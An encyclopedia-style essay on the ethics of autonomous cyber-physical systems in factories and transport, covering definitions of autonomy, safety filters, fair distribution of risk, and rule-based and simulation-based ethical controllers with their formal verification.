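# The ethics of autonomous cyber-physical systems in industry and other civilian settings

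## What an autonomous cyber-physical system is and what it means for one to behave ethically

A cyber-physical system uses networked computing to sense and act on physical processes. The definition in *cyber-physical systems CPS*, a glossary entry from the American standards institute NIST, covers "engineered interacting networks of physical and computational components", and the entry lists uses including traffic management, energy supply and manufacturing. Some of these systems now run for long periods with no person at the controls. The ethics of such systems is the study of how they should behave during those periods, how engineers can build that behaviour in, and which functions people should keep, a problem engineers call function allocation.

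*Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems* (Trentesaux and Karnouskos, 2021) gives two examples. One is a factory that supervises its own building and production. Sensors locate the workers and the automated guided vehicles, which are driverless carts that carry material between machines. The plant's software can halt a dangerous machine, sound an alarm or open the exit doors. The other is a driverless train. It combines readings from its own equipment with a map of the line, and controls when to stop and open the doors.

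Neither example makes much sense without people, since a door that opens during a fire saves only those who walk through it. Trentesaux and Karnouskos therefore write of cyber-physical *human* systems, and treat people, machinery and computing as one integrated system. NIST also lists human components among the parts on its research programme's website. There is a practical reason to include people. Damm, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems*, point to several air crashes that happened because the pilot was mistaken about which state the autopilot was in. An engineer who examined such an autopilot by itself might find nothing wrong with it. They add that the human element ties a system's design to the social setting in which it operates. Workers are also unusual components because they are among the people the system can hurt.

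### Automated and autonomous

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, distinguish automated from autonomous systems using wording from a 2016 report of the US Defense Science Board. An automated system follows prescriptive rules that permit no deviation. An autonomous system can put together different courses of action and choose among them to pursue a goal, based on what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues (2017), writing for a French advisory commission on research ethics in computing, instead define autonomy as the capacity to operate independently of a human operator or another machine, with "nontrivial behavior in a complex and changing environment".

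A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with a set value and switches the heating on or off. It is automated on either definition, because it has only one response to select for each reading. It may run for years without an operator, so independence from people cannot be enough to make a machine autonomous.

A guided vehicle that always stops for people is a harder case. Its surroundings are complex and changing, since people move about a factory as they please, and it may need good sensors and sophisticated software to tell a person from a pallet. But it is an automated machine rather than an autonomous one, because its response never varies. Bonnemains and colleagues give context-adapted action as a typical example of non-trivial behaviour, whereas this vehicle stops in the same way for a visitor who strays into its path and for a worker who needs that aisle to escape a fire.

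Now suppose that the vehicle can slow down, wait, or pass the person on either side, and that it picks one based on where the person is heading, how heavy its load is and who else is in the aisle. This vehicle is autonomous under both definitions, because its designers chose the criteria but left the choice of response to the vehicle.

The third machine follows its program just as strictly as the thermostat does, but the distinction depends on whether the designers worked out the response to each situation beforehand. A more serious objection is that the line is blurred. A vehicle with two stored detours and a table for choosing between them falls somewhere between the second case and the third, and it is not obvious that assigning it to either one is useful.

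Grinbaum and colleagues accept that autonomy comes in degrees. They describe a continuum for supervised robots, from complete human control to a machine that performs most functions while the operator keeps only general oversight. A drone that navigates by itself while a person interprets its camera images falls in between. They conclude that researchers should judge the autonomy of the human–robot system, not of the robot in isolation. This is sensible, but their continuum measures how much people have handed over, not how much latitude the machine has. People have handed a thermostat its whole task, for example, but it has almost no latitude.

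A system's freedom to choose how it acts makes the ethics difficult. The designers of a factory vehicle that always stops for people have already decided that people come before deliveries. If they let the vehicle choose a path instead, they leave part of that decision to be made on the factory floor, in circumstances they may never have imagined.

### Ethical design and ethical behaviour

The ethics of an autonomous system can refer to ethical design, which concerns the conduct of the people who build and use the system, or to ethical behaviour, which concerns what the system itself decides and does. Data scientists who sign a charter on fairness, accuracy, confidentiality and transparency are making a promise about ethical design. Trentesaux and Karnouskos assume such conduct as a necessary condition and devote their paper to ethical behaviour. Bonnemains and colleagues divide the field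 into three subjects: reflection on the research and design of autonomous machines, reflection on their use, misuse and place in society, and the technical attempt to put ethics into a machine. The first two fall under ethical design, and the third aims at ethical behaviour.

A fire in a plant shows how an ethical question about a system's design can lead to one about its behaviour. Suppose the system running the plant only sounds an alarm, although indoor positioning would let it guide workers to a safe exit. Trentesaux and Karnouskos ask whether designers who leave that technology out have acted ethically, which is a question about design. If the designers include it, the system may have to decide who can leave first and who must wait at greater risk. Adding the capability therefore creates an ethical question about the system's behaviour.

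Bonnemains and colleagues aim at reasoning that a human observer could consider ethical. Trentesaux and Karnouskos consider a behaviour ethical insofar as it fits a society's cultural expectations about morality and equity. Both standards apply to conduct seen from outside, so a machine does not need a conscience to meet them. The second is convenient for engineers, who can ask people what they expect. But if a society's expectations are unjust, a machine that meets them still counts as ethical by this standard.

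Engineers also cannot assume that people expect the same of a machine as of one another. Bonnemains and colleagues cite an experiment by Malle and colleagues (2015) on a variant of the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to another track, where it will kill one. Participants judged the behaviour differently depending on whether a human, a humanoid robot or a machine-like robot faced the dilemma. A controller that follows human norms may therefore not behave as people want it to.

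### Deciding by rules and deciding by outcomes

Trentesaux and Karnouskos think two theories from moral philosophy are especially useful to engineers. The first is deontology, by which they mean deciding with the help of immutable ethical rules. (Philosophers use the word more broadly, for theories on which some acts are wrong even when their results are good.) Their example of a rule for ethical design is that a researcher must not design a system that discloses personal data, and their example for ethical behaviour is that a robot must not harm a human. Rules are useful after an accident because investigators can compare what the system did with what the rule required. But rules can conflict. Bonnemains and colleagues mention a motorway on which cars must drive at 80 km/h or more, and a rule for black ice that caps their speed at 30 km/h. Ranking the rules by context resolves that conflict,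 but it can't resolve a true dilemma, in which every option overrides some moral principle, and it doesn't help where nobody wrote a rule. A rule may also be less complete than it seems. "Emergency stop in case of fire" leaves open exactly when a train should stop, which matters because evacuation is dangerous in a tunnel or on a high bridge. A human driver understands this, but the designers of a driverless train have to notice it for themselves.

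The second theory is consequentialism, which means deciding by outcomes. In design, Trentesaux and Karnouskos give the example of a researcher who chooses the approach that minimises the risk of hijacking. In behaviour, a consequentialist robot always acts to minimise casualties. This method still works in situations nobody foresaw, provided the system can predict the results of its actions. But somebody must first decide which outcomes count, put numbers on them and set how far ahead to look, which could be seconds, days or years. The results may be hard to explain even to experts, and people may find them unacceptable. In the trolley case, minimising deaths means diverting the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. It also means pushing a heavy man off a bridge if his body would stop the trolley and save the five, which many people who would divert the trolley would refuse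 to do. A designer who instructs a robot always to minimise casualties has taken a side on this question, perhaps without having thought about it.

A machine can use both ethical rules and predicted consequences to decide what to do. Trentesaux and Karnouskos propose an ethical controller, a component that selects among possible actions by either method or both.

### Testing a definition

Trentesaux and Karnouskos define ethical behaviour for a whole system, including the people in it. The system's emergent behaviour (the behaviour that arises from all the parts acting together) must accord with the ethical expectations "expressed by all the stakeholders involved or impacted by its activities". Under this definition, a plant's neighbours are stakeholders as much as its owners are.

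Stakeholders disagree about how a system should behave. Trentesaux and Karnouskos suggest, as one ethical behaviour for a factory, that when an operator working alongside a cobot (a robot designed to share a workspace or a task with a person) grows tired, the system eases the operator's work and informs the managers. The operator may welcome the easier work but resent the report to the managers, and the managers may feel the opposite. No behaviour then meets both sets of expectations, so on a literal reading the system cannot behave ethically.

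Trentesaux and Karnouskos say that stakeholders need either a consensus or a hierarchy that settles contradictions. In a secular society, for instance, the law stands above personal religious requirements. This is a reasonable solution, but it changes the definition. An ethical system is now one that meets the expectations that remain after somebody has ranked them, and most of the moral judgment is in the ranking. The definition also counts only expressed expectations. A contractor who is on site for one day, or a passenger who has never thought about tunnel fires, has expressed none, and it would be strange if the system owed them nothing for that reason.

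The other difficulty is that a system may not behave ethically even if every person and machine in it does. One would expect it to, but Trentesaux and Karnouskos concede that nobody can guarantee it. Suppose twenty guided vehicles each respond to a fire alarm by pulling into the nearest side passage to leave the aisle free for people. If that passage leads to the fire exit, together they block it. The same problem arises on a larger scale when several systems work side by side, because each system's decisions change the conditions under which the others decide, and the best choice for each may not be the best for all.

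Trentesaux and Karnouskos rightly conclude that someone has to observe and judge the behaviour of the whole system, since inspecting its parts is not enough. They leave to further research the converse question of whether a system can still behave ethically when one of its parts has broken down or an intruder has tampered with it. This may be the more pressing question for a working factory, where parts often break down.

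### Why the question arises now

Trentesaux and Karnouskos give three reasons why engineers have to face these problems. One is decision autonomy, a system's freedom over what it decides and how. They have in mind Industry 4.0, a vision of manufacturing in which networked machines and people continually interact, negotiate and decide, which makes the result hard to predict. Damm and colleagues describe the same shift, saying that as machines take over perception and decision-making, people do less low-level control and more analysis and planning with the machines.

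According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics, 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. These figures measure the spread of automation but are a poor measure of autonomy, because they cover industrial robots of every kind, including arms that repeat one fixed movement all day. Transport and logistics robots are more similar to the guided vehicles discussed above, and suppliers sold 117,500 of them in 2025, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). That count is based on a sample of 238 suppliers and does not separate vehicles that only stop from vehicles that choose a path.

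Humanoid robots attract more attention, and the distinction between automated and autonomous is useful in assessing them. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech news report, describes a humanoid called Figure 02 that worked for eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, in the United States. It loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts in more than 1,250 hours. It performed the same operation throughout, in a setting that people had prepared and guarded, while the workers around it moved between tasks and dealt with the exceptions. Despite its human shape, the robot's job was closer to that of the vehicle that always stops than to that of the vehicle that steers around people. IFR likewise reports that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. Decision autonomy on the factory floor is growing from a low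 base and is still well short of the vision of Industry 4.0.

Another reason is that the environment is unpredictable. Designers cannot list in advance every situation that a system will meet, so they turn to machine learning, which lets the system adapt but also makes it harder to predict. Even simple work involves situations that are hard to anticipate. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, a Chinese news report, follows fifteen humanoids that load and unload parts at a maker of wheel bearings. When the robots arrived, they could not hold the parts steadily and needed about 15,000 practice grasps. The engineers then had to keep refining the training data to hold the success rate above 98%, because of oil on the floor, people walking past and changes in the light. A railway line, which is open to weather and trespassers, will be harder to anticipate than a bearing plant.

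The remaining reason is social acceptance. Trentesaux and Karnouskos expect the public to be suspicious of autonomous systems at first, and think that even a minor decision that people judge wrong could stigmatize such systems for a long time. Damm and colleagues also think a design must earn acceptance, and they report that a lack of confidence in the perception of highly autonomous systems already holds back driverless vehicles. Social acceptance is a good reason for companies to care about ethics, but a weaker reason for a system to behave well, since people may accept a system that treats its workers badly as long as it does so out of sight. It also had little influence on the industry as of 2021. Trentesaux and Karnouskos had discussed driverless trains with people in the rail business, who were concentrating on image detection, power control and energy management, and much less on the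 decisions that the train would have to make.

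## What ethics adds to safety engineering

Engineers already study the dependability of machines, which covers properties such as reliability, safety and security. In *Ethical Behaviour of Autonomous Non-Military Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), Trentesaux and Rault proposed adding ethicality, a system's ethical behaviour, which engineers would specify and assess as they do the other properties. They argued that autonomous systems still had few uses in industry, partly because nobody could guarantee that machines which learn and cooperate would behave safely. Some autonomous road vehicles had already injured people.

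Thekkilakattil and Dodig-Crnkovic, in *Ethics Aspects of Embedded and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), counted ethical aspects among a system's extra-functional properties, which concern how a system does its job rather than what the job is. A guided vehicle's function is to carry pallets, while its extra-functional properties include how often it breaks down and, on this view, how it behaves around the people it passes.

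### The components of ethicality

*Ethical stakes of Industry 4.0* (Trentesaux and Caillaud) attributes six components to *Designing Ethical Cyber-Physical Industrial Systems* (Trentesaux and Rault, 2017): trustworthiness, safety, security, altruism, accountability and equitability. Trentesaux and Caillaud also give a table of ethical stakes in the factory, and some of its entries fit these abstract terms well.

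For safety, a machine might shut itself down when it calculates that a planned action would harm someone. For security, a production system might watch for sabotage and cyber-attacks. Altruism is less familiar, and requires an "intelligent product" on the line to raise the alarm if it detects an operator lying on the floor, even though it did not cause the collapse. Trentesaux and Karnouskos would also have the system ask people nearby to help and collect data for the medics.

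The other components need examples from outside the table. Trustworthiness, which here includes the explicability of AI, would require an inspection system to give the operator a reason when it rejects a part. A driverless train would be accountable if it recorded why it chose a stopping place, so that investigators could reconstruct the decision. Scheduling software that gave the heaviest lifts to the newest workers every day would fail on equitability, even if each lift were within the legal limit.

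This list makes safety and security components of ethicality, even though ethicality was supposed to stand beside them. Trentesaux and Caillaud treat ethics as the broader concept, with safety as one part of what is good, whereas Trentesaux and Karnouskos call safety a dimension that complements machine ethics. An engineer who had to report on safety and ethicality separately would not know which heading a collision belongs under.

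Measurement is a bigger problem. Engineers can state reliability in hours between failures, but there is no unit for altruism. Trentesaux and Caillaud accept that ethics has yet to be formalised, controlled and evaluated. Until then, engineers cannot treat ethicality as a measurable property, and it is more useful to ask whether ethics adds any requirements that safety engineering does not already cover.

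### The case that safety engineering is enough

A safety engineer could say that ethics adds nothing. In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. To cover the case of the operator lying on the floor, the engineer adds "worker collapses and nobody notices" to the list of hazards. The machine described as altruistic can then be treated as an ordinary detector with a response time and a failure rate. Trentesaux and Karnouskos's examples of ethical behaviour include keeping temperature and noise within set limits and halting a machine that may hurt workers, both of which safety engineers did long before anyone spoke of ethicality.

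Safety engineers can also constrain machines that are too complicated to predict. They place a safety filter between the controller, which issues commands, and the motors and brakes that carry them out. The filter checks each command against a fixed bound and blocks or limits any that would breach it. For example, if the controller commands a speed above the limit, the filter passes on the limit instead.

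The limit can depend on the surroundings. Suppose a guided vehicle takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 0.2v + v²/2 metres to stop from speed v. If someone is standing 2 metres ahead, the vehicle can stop in time only if its speed is at most about 1.8 metres per second, so the filter reduces a command for 2.5 to 1.8. If the person is 1 metre ahead, the limit falls to about 1.2.

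The filter's main advantage is that it does the same thing whatever produced the command. It is a few lines of arithmetic, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than a controller that learns. In *The emergence of ethics engineering in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Leitão and Karnouskos describe an autonomous car that at first keeps to the speed limit but learns to break it by observing other cars. A filter outside the part that learns would still hold the car to the limit.

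Standards and laws set many of the bounds. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people, including limits on contact force and pressure. The EU adopted a new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, to replace its Machinery Directive from January 2027. The regulation covers machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, such as those that learn. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to design control systems that keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and let people correct it at any time to keep it safe. It does not cover trains, which have separate rules.

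An inspector can check requirements like these, and a safety engineer may fairly ask what an inspector would check for ethics. *Ensuring Ethics of Cyber-Physical and Human Systems* offers designers a guideline, but describes it as a first step that needs several improvements before it is mature and applicable. A later French project, ETHICS40, was still gathering questions in September 2023, when about fifteen people, including researchers and industrialists, met for its first debate. *Enjeux éthiques dans l'industrie 4.0*, the report of that debate, says the organisers would use it to work out further questions. The project's entry in *CE10*, a listing by the French research funding agency ANR, promises a guide to good practice and describes a prototype software tool that factories would try out. This work may turn out well, but it is still far from giving inspectors a requirement as checkable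 as a force limit.

### Who bears the risk

I would not expect safety engineers to supply the best reply to this argument, but two of them do.

Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, start from the rule that a system's overall risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They think engineers can express many ethical problems, at least partly, as safety trade-offs in which one risk rises so that another can fall. But they find that, outside the nuclear industry, many guidance documents offer little help with such trade-offs and require only that the total risk be ALARP.

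A requirement on the total number of injuries doesn't determine who is protected. Suppose that a plant's vehicles injure six loaders and two cleaners every ten years, and that the plant can afford measures that would prevent two of these injuries. Menon and Alexander describe one approach, "fairness in improvement", which aims for a similar reduction in every risk and would leave five loaders and one cleaner injured. Another approach, "fairness in outcome", aims for a similar level of every risk, so it starts with the largest and would leave four loaders and two cleaners injured. Six people are injured either way, so both plans would meet the same requirement on the total. But the choice affects who gets hurt, and the cleaners would probably want to know who made it. Menon and Alexander report that Google had partly adopted fairness in outcome for its cars by giving priority to avoiding unprotected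 road users.

A new system can also lower the overall risk while making some people worse off. Menon and Alexander imagine an autonomous car that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid a collision. Small pedestrians then bear a disproportionate share of the risk, and nobody has asked for their consent. Menon and Alexander conclude that designers must explicitly justify any such transfer of risk, even when the overall risk falls.

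This is a good argument because it uses only quantities that safety engineers already work with. They could respond by adding a requirement about how risk is distributed, and perhaps they should, but they would then be making an ethical judgement, even if they didn't call it one. *A Safety-Case Approach for Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Menon and Alexander, 2017) proposes something similar. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, and the paper extends this approach to ethical considerations. This would at least require designers to write down their decisions.

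### Three requirements from the factory floor

Trentesaux and Caillaud's table provides some harder tests, because several of its entries have nothing obvious to do with distributing injuries.

The first entry is that a production monitoring system will never disclose the performance of operators. No ordinary safety requirement would cover this, since nobody is in physical danger when a manager reads that one operator packs fewer boxes than another. Security requirements don't cover it either, because they keep out intruders, and the person reading the figures may be the manager who bought the system. Data protection law comes closer to covering it. Leitão and Karnouskos rate compliance with the EU's data protection regulation as easy and high priority, but someone still has to decide which purposes justify looking at the figures.

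Ethics therefore adds a requirement here, although a rule never to disclose a person's performance is too strong. Besides the report to managers about a tired operator, Trentesaux and Karnouskos want a system to tell a team leader when a worker makes too many non-ergonomic movements. Both messages reveal something about how a person is performing, so an absolute ban would rule them out. A designer would have to specify what counts as performance and who may learn of it.

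Another entry requires that the system never make too many demands on a supervisor, or ask for a reaction to a disturbance without first ensuring that the supervisor understands the situation. Safety engineers would recognise most of this, because an overloaded supervisor misses alarms. EU machinery law goes beyond preventing accidents and requires manufacturers to reduce the operator's fatigue and psychological stress to the minimum possible, and to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. Ethicality seems to add nothing to this, except perhaps a reason to care about a supervisor who is miserable at work but whose mistakes are harmless. Taken literally, the ethical version is also more dangerous. If a reactor is overheating and the only person who can shut it down does not yet understand the problem, the system should still ask that person to shut it down.

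The fire is the most difficult case. According to the table, a supervision system must guide operators towards the exits while minimising the total number of injured people. A conventional safety requirement covers the alarm and the doors. Trentesaux and Karnouskos point out that if a plant provides only these, workers are responsible for their own escape but cannot tell which doors are safer. A safety engineer could accept this criticism and add guidance as another way to reduce risk.

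Trentesaux and Caillaud see a dilemma here, because a system that guides people may have to put a cost or value on each serious injury, or on each worker. This is less new than they suggest. Whoever decides that a precaution is not "reasonably practicable" has already weighed its cost against the injuries it would prevent. But safety engineers do this in advance for workers in general, whereas the supervision system would do it during the fire for particular people whose positions it knows. It might send one of them by the slower route. A requirement to minimise injuries would permit that, but it does not address whether it is fair to that person.

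### What accident counts could show

Official counts of deaths and injuries could show whether safety engineering is working, though not whether it is enough, if they were compared with the number of robots in use. More than twice as many robots are at work as seven years earlier, so if the number of deaths had stayed level, the rate per robot would have fallen by more than half. Even that rate could mislead, because a robot behind a fence and a cobot at a shared bench expose people to very different risks. A better measure would be the rate per hour that people spend within reach of a machine, but those hours are much harder to find out.

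A count of injuries would also need more detail to be useful for assessing autonomy. Robots injure both a worker struck by an arm during maintenance and a worker hit by a vehicle that chose the wrong path, but only the second case involves a decision by the machine. No accident register would include the operator whose output figures reached the manager, so a factory could have a perfect safety record and still treat its workers in ways they had good reason to resent.

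### Why engineers hesitate

Despite such cases, engineering teams often regard ethical behaviour as an add-on, according to *Ethical Behaviour Aspects of Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Trentesaux and Karnouskos, 2020). The paper identifies five reasons for this, including the belief that safety studies are sufficient. It counters that belief with the example of the driverless train, whose rule for fires is incomplete.

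Leaving a feature out is a choice, as with the plant that only sounds an alarm, and Trentesaux and Karnouskos argue that designers have to justify it. This counts against the belief that ethics is not the engineer's problem, though that belief has some force, since an engineering degree gives no special authority to rank workers' interests against managers'.

Menon and Alexander give a further reason. People rarely blame a driver who makes the wrong choice in the second before a collision, unless the driver was negligent. When a machine drives, its developers made the relevant decisions months earlier, so the public may hold them to a higher standard. Automation thus moves this responsibility from drivers to engineers, whether or not the engineers want it.

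Trentesaux and Caillaud also suspect more ordinary motives, namely that researchers prefer to stay in areas they know and find technical problems easier to grasp. As a remedy, they propose an "ethical filter" (unrelated to a safety filter), in which researchers would routinely ask whether their work raises ethical issues. The proposal is modest and would take very little effort to try.

Leitão and Karnouskos tried to measure how much attention the subject gets. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for English-language documents whose title, abstract or keywords contained "ethics" or "ethical" together with "artificial intelligence", "cyber-physical system" or "intelligent system". They analysed the 3,815 results with language-processing software and human review. Publications grew exponentially over the last five years covered, and the main areas of application were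 medicine and autonomous driving. Only 68 documents, about 1.8%, dealt directly with ethics and industrial cyber-physical systems, and security was especially prominent in these.

The 1.8% figure is the industrial share of writing on ethics and intelligent systems. The share of industrial research that considers ethics might be higher or lower. The search also depends on the word "ethics", so it would miss a paper on how to avoid exhausting a supervisor that used the term "ergonomics" instead. It might also miss a paper on cobots that never mentioned artificial intelligence. The study is therefore good evidence that few people discuss industrial systems under the heading of ethics, but weak evidence that engineers neglect ethical problems, because safety engineers claim to deal with those problems under other headings.

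Leitão and Karnouskos also found that most authors worked in the United States and Britain, followed by countries such as Germany, Canada and Australia. They infer that the countries where these systems are most widespread are also the most concerned about ethics. That may be true, but these countries publish a lot on most subjects, and a search limited to English favours several of them.

### The people who decide

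In *A Framework for Ethics in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, Khargonekar and Sampath approach the subject through ethical design. They reject technological determinism, the idea that technology develops along its own path and society merely adapts. Because people choose what to build, the useful task is to identify who makes those choices and when.

Khargonekar and Sampath's framework has two dimensions. The first is how far a technology has developed: basic research, early-stage work with prototypes, developing technologies such as autonomous cars, and mature ones such as aviation. The second is whether an individual, a corporation or a government is making the decision. Ethical issues are clearest in mature technologies, where guidelines exist and the task is mostly to comply with them and keep them up to date. They are hardest to identify in basic research. Khargonekar and Sampath suggest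 that researchers imagine their project has succeeded completely and been combined with other technologies, then ask what new problems would arise.

Their example of an early-stage technology is the autonomous greenhouse, which could save resources and raise yields. If it works, poorer farmers may be unable to afford it, and somebody will have to decide what to charge for the weather data it needs, which public money helped to produce. A hazard analysis would not identify either problem, because both can arise when the greenhouse works as intended.

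Khargonekar and Sampath recommend that corporations set up review boards, ways for staff to raise concerns, and ethical checkpoints along a product's life, especially when it passes from one team to another. Governments make and enforce policy, but usually only once a technology is already developing or mature. Most of this advice concerns who should ask ethical questions and when. The framework offers engineers little help when the answers conflict, beyond a choice of classical ethical theories and an appeal to the common good.

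Its value is clearer in their main example, the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner that had two fatal crashes. Khargonekar and Sampath quote a 2019 *New York Times* report on an internal complaint by a Boeing engineer, Curtis Ewbank. According to the complaint, engineers and a chief test pilot had wanted to study adding a system called synthetic airspeed, which Ewbank believed could have reduced the risks that contributed to the crashes, but an executive decided against it because of the potential cost and effect on pilot training. If the complaint is accurate, the engineers had done the safety engineer's job of noticing a risk and proposing a way to reduce it, but the executive made the decision that mattered.

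## How a machine can be built to choose on ethical grounds

To make a machine weigh ethical considerations for itself, engineers can give it formal rules that exclude or rank plans, or they can have it simulate each possible action and score the result. Researchers have built working versions of both, mostly in simulations and on small laboratory robots.

### Rules that filter and rank plans

Bonnemains and colleagues write moral theories as formulas that a computer can apply. They describe a situation as a list of facts, each with two opposite values, such as "five people are alive" and "five people are dead". The machine has a set of possible decisions, which always includes doing nothing. Each decision leads to an event that changes some of the facts. The machine then uses each theory's formula to classify every decision as acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined.

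Bonnemains and colleagues test their formulas on the case of a heavy man on a bridge, whose body would stop a runaway trolley before it killed five people. The utilitarian formula compares the good facts that each decision produces, and then the bad ones, and accepts a decision only if it does better on both. It accepts pushing the man, because five people alive are better than one and one death is better than five. The deontological formula depends only on the nature of the decision, not its results. The researchers label pushing "bad" and doing nothing "neutral", so this formula rejects pushing and accepts doing nothing.

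Their third formula expresses the doctrine of double effect, which allows a decision with harmful side effects if the decision is not bad in itself, the harm is neither the goal nor the means, and the harm is in proportion to the good. Pushing the man fails because it is labelled bad in itself, and also because his death is the means of saving the five. Doing nothing seems to fail too, since five deaths are out of proportion to one life saved. A machine that followed this doctrine would then have no acceptable decision.

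The designers have to specify that pushing someone off a bridge is bad, and whether human lives outrank valuable goods, because these calculations take such judgements as premises. Bonnemains and colleagues think the formal approach is useful partly because it shows exactly where these subjective judgements lie. I think they are right, since an inspector can question a label in a file more easily than a designer's intuition. But they also assume that the machine knows every decision it could make and all the effects of each one, and no machine in a burning factory would know that much.

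Doing nothing is a decision too, so a machine still needs a way to rank its options when every one is unacceptable. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) provides one by building an ethical policy into the way a machine selects its plans. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) defines such a policy as a finite set of principles, each ranked against every other, with ties allowed. A planning system proposes several plans and lists the principles each would breach, and the machine picks the plan whose breaches are least serious.

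A guided vehicle might follow three principles, in descending order of importance: do not injure a person, do not block an escape route, and do not damage goods. If one plan would block an escape route and the other would crush a pallet, the vehicle crushes the pallet.

In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) describe their own example, unmanned aircraft. The notes on each plan recorded any collisions it might cause and any Rules of the Air it would break. The researchers assumed that earlier testing had made normal operation ethical, so they used the ethical policy only in exceptional circumstances.

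They then checked the program by model checking, which uses software to explore every possible run of a program and test whether a stated property always holds. They proved that whenever the machine chose a plan that breached a principle, every other available plan was worse. The proof covers only what the machine chooses "to the best of its beliefs", in Dennis and colleagues' words, meaning according to the information it has stored. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) explains that the machine relies on external software to identify which principles a plan would breach. If that software overlooks a worker behind a pallet, the machine may choose the plan that hits the worker, even though the proof is correct.

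Ranking rules is a crude way to settle conflicts between them. In my example, avoiding any risk of injury ranks above keeping an escape route clear, so the vehicle would block the route during a fire to avoid a small chance of bruising someone's ankle. Dennis and Fisher accept that researchers do not yet understand how much information about severity and uncertainty such principles should include.

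Rules also don't cover every situation. Designers can allow exceptions, such as permitting a lie that would protect someone, but Bonnemains and colleagues point out that designers must then write down every exception. Charisi and colleagues think that formal rules work best in limited domains where designers can predict the context. Designers must also choose one interpretation of a term such as "harm" before the machine starts work.

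Machines can also learn principles from examples. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth, a system that compares two options on features such as harm and respect for autonomy. It uses ethicists' verdicts on sample cases to work out a general principle for preferring one option to another. It might learn to accept a large loss of privacy to avoid a slight loss of patient safety. Its developers later connected it to a simulated care robot, which chose among six actions, including recharging itself and reminding a patient to take medicine. Bonnemains and colleagues doubt that generalising from examples can produce the right principle for a dilemma, because so much depends on context.

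### Simulating each action

A consequence engine can work without a rule for every situation. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes one that Winfield had built with other colleagues for a robot that sees a person walking towards a hole. The engine simulates each action open to the robot and scores the outcome for the robot and for the person: 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot continues its task. Otherwise it takes the action that is least bad for the person. The robot may therefore bump into someone on purpose to keep them out of the hole, which a simple rule against collisions would forbid.

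Winfield's team tested the engine on e-pucks, small and simple robots, with other e-pucks playing the people. When one "person" approached the hole, the robot diverted it every time. When two did, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The result depended on which "person" moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both, so the failures do not show that the robot had the wrong priorities.

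Dennis and colleagues wanted more assurance than experiments can give, so they rebuilt the engine in a form that a model checker could examine. They put a robot and two people on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that if it detected a person in danger and had a safe path to that person, the person never fell in. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person.

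One of the two people never fell, but the other fell with a probability of about 72%. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal, and the hole then blocked its way to the second person. The engine simulates only one action at a time, so it could not take into account that this move might leave the robot unable to help later. A robot can thus have the property that Dennis and colleagues verified and still move to a position from which it cannot help anyone.

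They also checked the engine on its own, using four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes, namely a fall or a collision for the human or the robot. That makes 65,536 cases, and the model checker confirmed that the engine kept to its order of priorities in all of them. The engine selected an action that would put a person in the hole only if every other action would do so too.

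The proof takes the priorities and scores as given. The rebuilt engine adds up the scores of all the people affected. With the scores above, the robot bumping into three people (12 points) would count as worse than one person falling into the hole (10 points). The case study had only two people, so this problem never arose, but it easily could in a factory. The engine also treats any harm to a person as worse than any harm to the robot. Dennis and colleagues point out that it cannot make an exception for a robot that has to move "too close" to someone to avoid being destroyed.

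Some outcomes are also hard to simulate. A robot can extrapolate a person's path towards a hole, but Dennis and Fisher observe that simulation helps little in judging risks to people's free will, or to privacy within a family or a small group of health workers. They propose an arbiter that applies explicit rules to evidence from separate modules, each handling one ethical feature. The safety module could run simulations while the privacy module used a different method.

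### The ethical controller

Trentesaux and Karnouskos also combine the two methods, hoping that each will make up for the other's weaknesses. Their ethical controller monitors events, such as a fire alarm, and the system's internal state. A classifier sorts each pair of event and state into one of three categories, and each category has its own strategy:

- **Normal, with no ethical risk.** The controller works as a conventional one does, with a safety filter on its commands.
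- **Recognised, but with ethics at risk.** The controller applies deontological rules. If they leave several actions open, it predicts the results of each and picks the best. If they leave none, it looks for the action that limits the ethical risks as far as possible.
- **Unrecognised.** No rules apply, so the controller predicts the results of a set of default behaviours and picks the best of those.

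The predictions come from a digital twin, a simulation of the system that uses its live data. When the controller has relied on predictions, it logs the decision before acting, so that investigators can later find out why it acted that way. Designers can also review the logs of unrecognised situations offline, confirm or correct each decision, and add the situation to the classifiers of a whole fleet. The controller should then need its default behaviours less and less. Trentesaux and Karnouskos also suggest training the system offline on automatically generated scenarios, including dilemmas.

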